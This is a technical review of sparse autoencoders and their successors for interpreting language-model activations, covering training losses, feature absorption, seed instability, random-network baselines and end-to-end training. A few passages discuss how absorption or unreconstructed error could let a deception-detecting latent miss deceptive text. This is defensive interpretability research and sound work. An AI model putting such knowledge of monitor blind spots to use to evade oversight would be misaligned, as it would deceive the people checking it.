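# After sparse autoencoders: successor methods and research priorities in the mechanistic interpretability of language models

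## What a sparse autoencoder does to a language model's activations

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, using the network's weights and internal activity as evidence. Developers design the process that trains a large language model, but training sets the model's billions of weights, so the model can translate or write code without anyone knowing the steps involved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's mechanisms as knowing enough about them to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. It divides the work into breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses. From 2023, the field's main tool for the first step was the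 sparse autoencoder (SAE), and several of the methods now proposed to replace it keep much of its design.

### Inside a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vector passes through a series of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this picture. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

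Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). At each token, attention picks out relevant earlier tokens and copies information from their vectors into the current one, which lets a model connect a pronoun with a name twenty words back. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero) to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. Each number the nonlinear function produces is the output of one MLP neuron. An activation is the vector for one token at any one of these points in the model.

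### Why single neurons resisted reading

Trying to understand language models one neuron at a time has mostly failed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they can infer little about what the model is doing from the fact that one is active.

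The favoured explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic", that the network represents as a direction in activation space. The more strongly the property holds, the further the activation extends in that direction. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. When a network uses nearly perpendicular directions, each feature slightly distorts the readings of the others, but the distortion is small if most features are absent most of the time. Each neuron then helps represent many features, so it appears to respond to a mix of unrelated inputs.

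Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of made-up features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it, computing h = Wx and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features and a two-dimensional middle layer, a network trained on features that were usually present kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, the network stored extra ones at angles to each other. Networks without the ReLU never did this. Elhage and colleagues added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and that caution still applies. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) calls superposition a "hypothesised cause" of polysemanticity, and some researchers argue that the field misinterpreted the evidence for it.

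A neuron can become polysemantic even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues prove with a small example. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron fires only in A, the model gets A right and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. This argument helped persuade the team to stop trying to build models with interpretable neurons and to analyse trained models instead.

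### The autoencoder

If features are directions and only a few are present at once, it might be possible to recover them from the activations alone. Many different combinations of directions add up to the same vector, but sparsity narrows the choice to combinations that use very few directions. Finding such a combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, so an SAE learns an approximate solution.

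Take an activation x with d numbers. The encoder turns it into a much longer list z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

x̂ = W_dec z + c

Here b and c are learned offsets. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, a set of directions in activation space, and each entry of z sets how much of one direction to use. Early papers call these entries features. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls them latents, to distinguish the units that an SAE learned from the features that the model is thought to have. Training does not guarantee that the two match.

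Training adjusts the matrices and offsets over billions of activations to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' values times a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without disentangling anything, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out. If λ is too large, the SAE loses information. The SAE can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking z and lengthening the dictionary directions to compensate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its dictionary direction.

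An SAE learns features without labels, and its loss doesn't depend on what the model does with an activation afterwards. The encoder is deliberately weak because Bricken and colleagues worried that a more powerful algorithm might extract features that the model itself can't access. One matrix and a ReLU are about as powerful as the model's own MLP layers.

For example, let the activation be x = (2, 2.25, 1.5), and let the dictionary have five directions of length one. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, every encoder offset is −0.5, and c is zero. The encoder takes the dot product of each direction with x, adds the offset, and sets negative results to zero.

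| Latent | Direction | Match with x | After offset | Value in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.00 | −2.50 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0) | −2.25 | −2.75 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0 |

Two latents are active. The decoder computes 1.0 × (0, 0, 1) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and gets x̂ = (1.5, 2, 1). The error is (0.5, 0.25, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.5625, about 5% of the squared length of x. With λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.35, and the total loss is 0.9125.

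Most of that error is avoidable. The offset correctly zeroes latent 5, which matched only faintly, but it also subtracts 0.5 from the two latents that should be active. The penalty in the loss encourages this kind of shrinkage. Two later designs separate choosing which latents are active from setting their size. TopK, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied to language models, keeps the K largest latents and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU, the design used in Gemma Scope, zeroes any latent below a learned threshold and leaves the others at full size. In the example, either TopK with K = 2 or JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the values at 1.5 and 3, and the squared error would fall to 0.0625.

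### Measuring the result

The two main numbers researchers use to describe an SAE are L0 and reconstruction error. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token (2 in the example). Reconstruction error is the part of the activation that x̂ fails to reproduce, and researchers usually report it relative to the error of always guessing the average activation. More active latents make a better copy, so lowering L0 tends to raise the error. Even a perfect score on both would prove little. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reach an L0 of 1 with no error, without explaining anything, by giving every activation its own entry.

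Researchers also can't tell from the size of an error whether the missing part mattered to the model, so they replace the activation with x̂ while the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions get. Lieberum and colleagues found that predictions consistently worsened more with SAEs on the residual stream than with SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although the relative reconstruction errors were roughly the same. Their likely explanation is that any one layer contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in that layer's output is small relative to the whole stream.

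How good an SAE's reconstructions look depends heavily on the measure used. Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE. Compared with setting the same activations to zero, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But the altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The compute comparison is more informative, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it.

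### Giving the latents names

A trained SAE is a list of numbered directions without labels. Researchers usually label one by running a large amount of text through the model, collecting the passages on which the latent is most active, and looking for what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues automated this by showing Anthropic's model Claude examples of a latent's activity and asking for an explanation. Claude then had to predict, from the explanation alone, how active the latent would be on text it had not seen. They scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and true values.

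The passages that activate a latent most strongly can make it look more specific than it is. One of Bricken and colleagues' best examples is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The second figure falls from 98% where the latent is strongly active to 25% where it is barely active. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people can also find plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions. Automated scores can be high even when a label is far too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that responded only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet the label "stop" still scored well.

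Treating a label as a hypothesis is safest. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a label as weakly supported if it rests only on hand-picked examples. For strong support, the survey requires tests on near misses, meaning text that resembles examples of the property but lacks it, and a description that distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

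### Probes, ablation and steering

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, such as whether a statement is true, labels a set of examples, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's activations. If a linear classifier succeeds, its weights give a direction for the property. Probes take little compute to train, so they are the natural alternative to an SAE when the property is known in advance. However, they cannot find a property that nobody thought of, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

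Ablation tests whether a model uses a component by removing it and seeing what changes. To ablate latent 4 in the example, the researcher subtracts its contribution, (1.5, 2, 0), from the original activation and passes the remainder, (0.5, 0.25, 1.5), to the next layer. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that the subtraction should start from the original activation x, not the reconstruction x̂, because x̂ lacks whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the harm from that gap would mix with the effect of the edit. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script.

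Steering adds a vector instead of removing one, often by holding a latent at a high value. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's researchers found a latent active on many kinds of programming mistake. When they forced it high, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. The model was also given a faulty program, and when they forced the latent strongly negative, it gave the output the program would produce without the bug. These results are hard to explain if the latent only reflects patterns in the training text, because the SAE had no access to the model's outputs.

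Intervention results are still evidence about the edited model, which may work differently from the original. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an intervention that changed a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway. Ablation can mislead in the opposite direction, since a backup pathway may compensate for the loss of a part that the model normally relies on.

### From one layer to production models

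In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published the result that made SAEs popular, shortly after Cunningham and colleagues independently reported similar work. They studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody could already explain. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and examined one with 4,096 most closely. One team member rated a sample of latents and neurons, without knowing which was which, for how well a single explanation fitted each. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis. The median latent scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

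Ratings from a single member of the team are weak evidence, but an automated test pointed the same way. Given the labels, a language model could tell which tokens a latent made more likely 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. The team also randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. They could interpret few of its latents apart from those for single tokens, which suggests that the readable latents in the original SAE partly reflected what the model had learned.

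It was unclear whether these results would hold in a commercial model until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many latents responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had trained only on text. Some concerned deception, power-seeking or flaws in computer security. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into these, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens. The following month, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published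 a dictionary for GPT-4 in which they had reduced the share of dead latents to 7%.

Both models were proprietary, and few outsiders could afford to train SAEs at such a scale. In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. It covers every layer of two of the company's open Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Training it took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind also changed the training method, partly to fix flaws found in the first release.

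## Where sparse autoencoder features fail, and how the failures are measured

Because an SAE's training loss rewards only reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, training favours a strange set of latents over a sensible one whenever the strange set has a lower loss. This causes some of the faults researchers have found. Others come from randomness in training or from tests that are too easy to pass.

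### Splitting and absorption

A general latent in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64 text, a format that encodes data as letters and digits, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They detect splits by training a probe on only the few latents that best predict a property. If adding one more latent raises the probe's F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03, they count the property as split.

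Splitting does little harm by itself, since people can still recognise both latents and may want the finer distinction. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that ablating only one of the two can make the property look less important to the model than it is.

Absorption is a more serious failure, in which a latent that appears to stand for a general property stays inactive on some tokens that have it, because a more specific latent carries the property there. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as perpendicular directions of length one. The activation for "sun" is the S direction alone, and the activation for "snake" is the sum of the two. An SAE can reconstruct both activations perfectly with a separate latent for each direction. It can also do so by adding the S direction to the "snake" latent's dictionary entry and subtracting the "snake" direction from the S latent's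 encoder. The S latent's dot product with the "snake" activation is then 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent stays inactive.

| Dictionary | Token | "Starts with S" latent | "Snake" latent | Penalty (before λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | sun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Separate | snake | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | sun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | snake | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The absorbed dictionary has the same error and a lower penalty, so training leads to it. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as an SAE moves from the separate version to the absorbed one, so there is no barrier between them. Weighting the penalty by the length of each dictionary direction, as Templeton and colleagues did, weakens the incentive but does not remove it. The new "snake" direction has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41, compared with 2 for the separate version. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but absorption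 still helps it by freeing a latent that can reduce the error elsewhere.

Hierarchy, in which one feature occurs only when another does, causes absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on artificial activations built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the two unrelated features.

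They then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent activates on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", which activates a latent for that word instead. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than ablating any other latent did. The effect disappeared when they first removed the latent's component along the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes a token only if the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. Absorption is a problem for safety monitors because a latent for deception that misses an unpredictable subset of deceptive text can look reliable in every example a researcher inspects.

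### Latents that miss similar text

Researchers still use the first-letter test, for example in *Tree SAE* (2026), but it covers only a property that is easy to check. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test that is not tied to one chosen property and needs no label. They collect 15 passages that activate a latent and ask a language model to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it.

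They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters, who did not know where each passage came from, judged that 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent were indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. Poor imitations therefore don't seem to explain the failures.

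The modest failure rate of about 6% among readable latents mostly applies to simpler ones, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that needed more context than a short snippet, which together made up almost four-fifths of their sample. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs they compared.

Meanwhile, wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better and get better scores for their labels, so which SAE looks best can depend on the measure. SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, includes reconstruction and label scores, and also tests latents on tasks such as classifying text with only a few of them or making a model forget a subject.

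### Whether a dictionary contains basic units

Early work on SAEs raised the hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) sets out three requirements for such a canonical set of features. It must be unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature in the set can be split into simpler ones.

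Stitching tests completeness by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing something. If a latent repeats something the smaller SAE already represents, adding it makes the reconstruction worse, because the reconstruction then includes the same thing twice. Most of the SAEs tested came from a single layer of GPT-2 Small and had between 768 and 98,304 latents.

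Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents from the larger SAE that scored below 0.7 against every latent in the smaller one tended to improve the smaller SAE when added to it. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new relative to an SAE half its size. One of them responds to "make sure". On inputs that activate this latent, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher.

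Larger dictionaries were more complete, but their latents were often less atomic. The sparsity penalty can explain this because it favours activating fewer latents. A small SAE can represent three shapes and three colours with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can give each of the nine combinations its own latent and activate only one. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time.

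The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary directions, so its decompositions are incomplete. It is also an SAE, with the same pressure towards convenient combinations, so there is no particular reason to think its parts are basic. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, but their results make it unlikely that we will find them just by training bigger SAEs.

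### Error that remains in larger dictionaries

Bigger dictionaries lower the reconstruction error, but with diminishing returns. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, increasing the number of latents from 3,072 to 98,304 cut the squared error from 1.89 to 1.14, while the number active on a token stayed between 42 and 44. The first doubling in that range reduced the error by 14% and the last by 6%.

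Some of this error is concentrated on inputs for which the dictionary has no suitable latent, as the "make sure" latent shows, so the error is not random noise. Adding latents can help with those inputs, but Lamsiyah and colleagues describe causes that a larger dictionary alone may not fix. The training data may contain too few examples of a concept. The encoder computes all the latents in one pass and can miss a better combination that a slower search on each input would find. Some concepts may also occupy several dimensions, or a curved surface, instead of a single direction.

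When researchers keep this error in place during an ablation, the model's behaviour depends partly on a vector that nobody has explained.

### Different latents from the same data

Uniqueness is easier to test than completeness, because researchers can train the same SAE twice, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights, and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for Llama 3 8B and found that the two SAEs shared only 30% of their latents. Because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, they matched them using an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing. SAEs trained on smaller models shared more of their latents, as did smaller SAEs trained on the same model.

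Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which latents recur. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. Many had a match in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group had a match in almost none.

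The unstable latents mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate. Even so, removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. The unstable latents' labels more often described spelling fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable latents.

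The unstable latents from different runs covered much the same region of activation space, although their individual directions differed. The SAEs seem to represent this region with different axes, so a researcher who studies one unstable latent may be studying an arbitrary direction within it.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue that consistency across runs should be an essential test for SAEs (*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, 2025). If latents change from run to run, other teams can't replicate findings about individual latents, and researchers have to relabel the latents of each new SAE. Their measure pairs the latents of two SAEs and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs, ignoring sign. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language-model activations. This is compatible with the 30% result, because an average similarity of 0.80 does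 not mean that 80% of latents match, and the two studies used different setups.

Song and colleagues support their optimism with a theorem that gives conditions under which only one dictionary can explain the data, apart from the order and scale of its entries. The dictionary must reconstruct sufficiently varied data perfectly with at most K active latents, and no two different combinations of K latents may add up to the same vector. They also tested SAEs on 16 known artificial features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. A TopK SAE scored 0.97 for recovering the true directions, and a standard SAE scored 0.63.

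Song and colleagues gave the TopK SAE the correct dictionary size and K, an advantage it would not have on a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another synthetic experiment in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features at K = 20 but only 23.4% at K = 50. Nobody knows the right K for a language model, or whether a single right value exists.

A latent can also be misleading even if it recurs in every run. Absorption, for example, comes from the training loss, so a new seed is unlikely to remove it. Some researchers have therefore made the matching tests stricter. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as shared only if both its encoder and its dictionary direction match. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the vision model DINOv2, also tests whether ablating either latent in a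 pair has the same effect on the model's output. The share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Readable latents in random networks

An SAE could pass many of these tests without revealing what a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. A language model labeled 100 latents sampled from each SAE. Each label was scored by whether a language model could use it to tell tokens that activated the latent from tokens that did not.

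In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, and reconstruction measures were similar. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token in a trained model a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell close to chance.

Bricken and colleagues' label scores distinguished their trained model from its randomised version, but that model had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models than for the trained ones, but the gap narrowed in larger models, which ranged up to 6.9 billion parameters.

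One plausible explanation is that text itself is highly structured. A random network receives the same vector each time a word appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word and a language model can label it correctly. This fits the finding that the random networks' latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while trained networks' latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. SAEs appear to find learned structure in trained models, but an average label score is a poor way to detect it. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline and measuring how abstract the latents are.

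### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the random-network result as one case of a wider problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper collects similar false findings from probes, SAEs and causal methods applied to random networks.

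Its proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first specifies a set of questions about the model, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The expected error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[D(the model's answer, the answer predicted by e)]

where the average runs over the questions. The researcher reports this error with its uncertainty and compares the result with a stated alternative, such as the same network with random weights. That need not be expensive. Twenty random versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and for some alternatives, such as a random rotation of the activations, the researcher needs only a single run of the model.

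Better baselines would catch many false findings, but they can't show which of several incompatible explanations is right when all of them answer the chosen questions equally well. Collecting more data of the same kind won't help either. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that it is the deepest source of trouble. Researchers can ask more discriminating questions, restrict the kinds of explanation allowed, or report every explanation that fits. For Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents, reporting every explanation would mean reporting the shared region instead of one SAE's axes.

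Researchers who think a network runs one particular algorithm may object to treating explanations as models built for a purpose, but they would still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. A benchmark without a baseline can also mislead researchers who care only whether a method is useful. The proposal exempts exploratory work that aims to produce hypotheses, which includes much of what people do with SAEs, but it is a problem when they report a hypothesis as a finding.

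### Which faults training can reduce

Better training can reduce some of these problems. Gerasimov and colleagues made SAE latents more stable across runs by pooling latents from several runs and initializing a new SAE with those most likely to recur. After brief tuning, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench. Absorption is harder to remove. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity was not enough, and later methods such as Matryoshka SAEs change the dictionary's structure instead.

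The October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues advises researchers to find out which limitation they face before choosing a repair. For example, a new rule for choosing active latents won't recover a concept missing from the training data. The survey also separates four claims that papers often conflate: that an SAE recovered the right structure, that its labels are accurate, that an explanation matches the model's computation, and that the latents help with a task. Evidence for one does not establish the others. A latent can be useful for steering even if the researcher is wrong about how the model normally uses it.

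Latents can be useful without being canonical. A latent for Einstein can help someone search a large body of text even though it divides into smaller parts. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues think the case for SAEs is strongest when a reusable set of latents helps people discover things or compare answers to many questions.

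SAEs are much less suited to showing that something is absent. If a latent for deception is inactive, a narrower latent may still carry the information, or the information may be in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

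## Changing the autoencoder's training goal and structure

An ordinary SAE's loss measures the size of its reconstruction errors, not their effect on the model's output. The SAE also treats every concept as a single direction and handles each token independently. Several proposed successors change one of these three choices but keep the basic design of a sparse code and a learned dictionary.

### Small errors that matter

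Suppose an activation has two parts. The first has a variance of 100, and later layers don't use it. The second is +1 before a singular verb and −1 before a plural one, so its variance is 1. Later layers multiply it by 4 to get the difference between the logits for "is" and "are", which gives the correct verb a probability of 98%.

An SAE that reproduces only the first part, and replaces the second with its average of zero, misses about 1% of the variance, but the model then picks between the two verbs at chance. An SAE that reproduces only the second part leaves the output unchanged but misses 99% of the variance, so its squared error is about 100 times higher.

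Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a direction in GPT-2 Small's activations that varies a lot but has little effect on the model's output. It is the direction of greatest variance before layer 10, mainly because of extreme values at the first token. At all other tokens, they replaced the activation's component along this direction with values from other text, which changed the output less than doing the same for any of the next 29 directions of greatest variance. An ordinary SAE still reproduced the direction faithfully, and had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from it.

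### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues' solution was end-to-end training, in which the loss compares the model's outputs instead of its activations. They insert the SAE's reconstruction at layer l, run the rest of the model with its weights frozen, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones, y:

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The constant φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. This loss does not reward the SAE for reproducing the activation itself.

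A second version also compares the activations at later layers:

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁ + β/(N − l) · Σₖ ‖â⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

Here N is the number of layers, k runs over the layers after the SAE, a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation at layer k without the SAE, and â⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation with the SAE in place. The SAE can still drop information at its own layer if doing so barely changes the activations in later layers.

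For a close comparison, Braun and colleagues chose three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that did similar damage to the model's predictions.

| Training goal | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about two and a half times as many active latents as the SAE trained only on the output. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably help. In automated tests, labels for the SAE also trained to match later layers scored at least as well as labels for the ordinary SAE. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

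The main risk is that the SAE may produce the right output through different computations from the model's usual ones. SAEs trained only on the output show signs of this. They changed the activations at later layers much more than an ordinary SAE did. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, which suggests that many dictionaries can give the same output. At layer 6, for tokens after the first, the reconstructions were only about 31% as long as the original activations. The model rescales its activations before each layer uses them, so this shrinkage has little effect on the output, but later layers add their results to much smaller activations than usual.

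Matching later layers largely removed these signs. Errors in those layers fell to about the level of an ordinary SAE, and the latents became similar across seeds. This makes a different route less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### A short fine-tune

End-to-end training is expensive because every step requires running the language model with and without the SAE, and then passing gradients back through it. Researchers also can't shuffle stored activations or reuse them to train several SAEs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added the output comparison only for the last 25 million tokens, typically 0.5% to 10% of training. The loss for this stage was

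L = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

with α reset on every batch so that the two terms had equal weight.

The fine-tune removed 20% to 50% of the extra prediction loss caused by the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat end-to-end training in about half the time with 40, 80 or 160 active latents. It did worse with 20 active latents, apparently because it had not finished converging. The end-to-end SAEs here trained on KL divergence plus squared error at the SAE's own layer, which differs from both of the losses Braun and colleagues used. The result therefore does not show that a fine-tune can replace their version that matches later layers.

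Much of the damage seems to have a simple cause. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights, which acts along only two directions, gave more than half of the benefit. Adding other corrections after the fine-tune helped very little.

But better predictions did not consistently make the latents more useful. On SAEBench, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved at tasks such as classifying text with a single latent, but got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. Changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and mixed. SAEs with full end-to-end training scored notably worse on several tests, including absorption, despite similar prediction loss. Karvonen suggests that their latents might be closer to what the model computes but harder to recognise with current tests. The latents might also simply be worse, and SAEBench results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

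### Finding the latents that change behaviour

A dictionary can preserve the model's output without showing which latents are responsible for a particular answer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), three researchers tried to use a latent's connections to later layers to predict whether it was responsible. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of MLP layers.

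When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two latents with very similar descriptions were active. Both responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent mostly fed later latents related to hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

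To find these connections, they measured how strongly each latent feeds later ones and weighted the results by how the latents are active together on real text. They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, suppressing only one latent had an effect on a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents to identify that one. The score is the correct latent's position in the ranking, scaled so that 0 is first, 1 is last and guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the passages that most activated each latent, 0.446 when also given the tokens each latent promotes, and 0.381 when given the downstream latents instead of those tokens. With all three, it scored 0.355.

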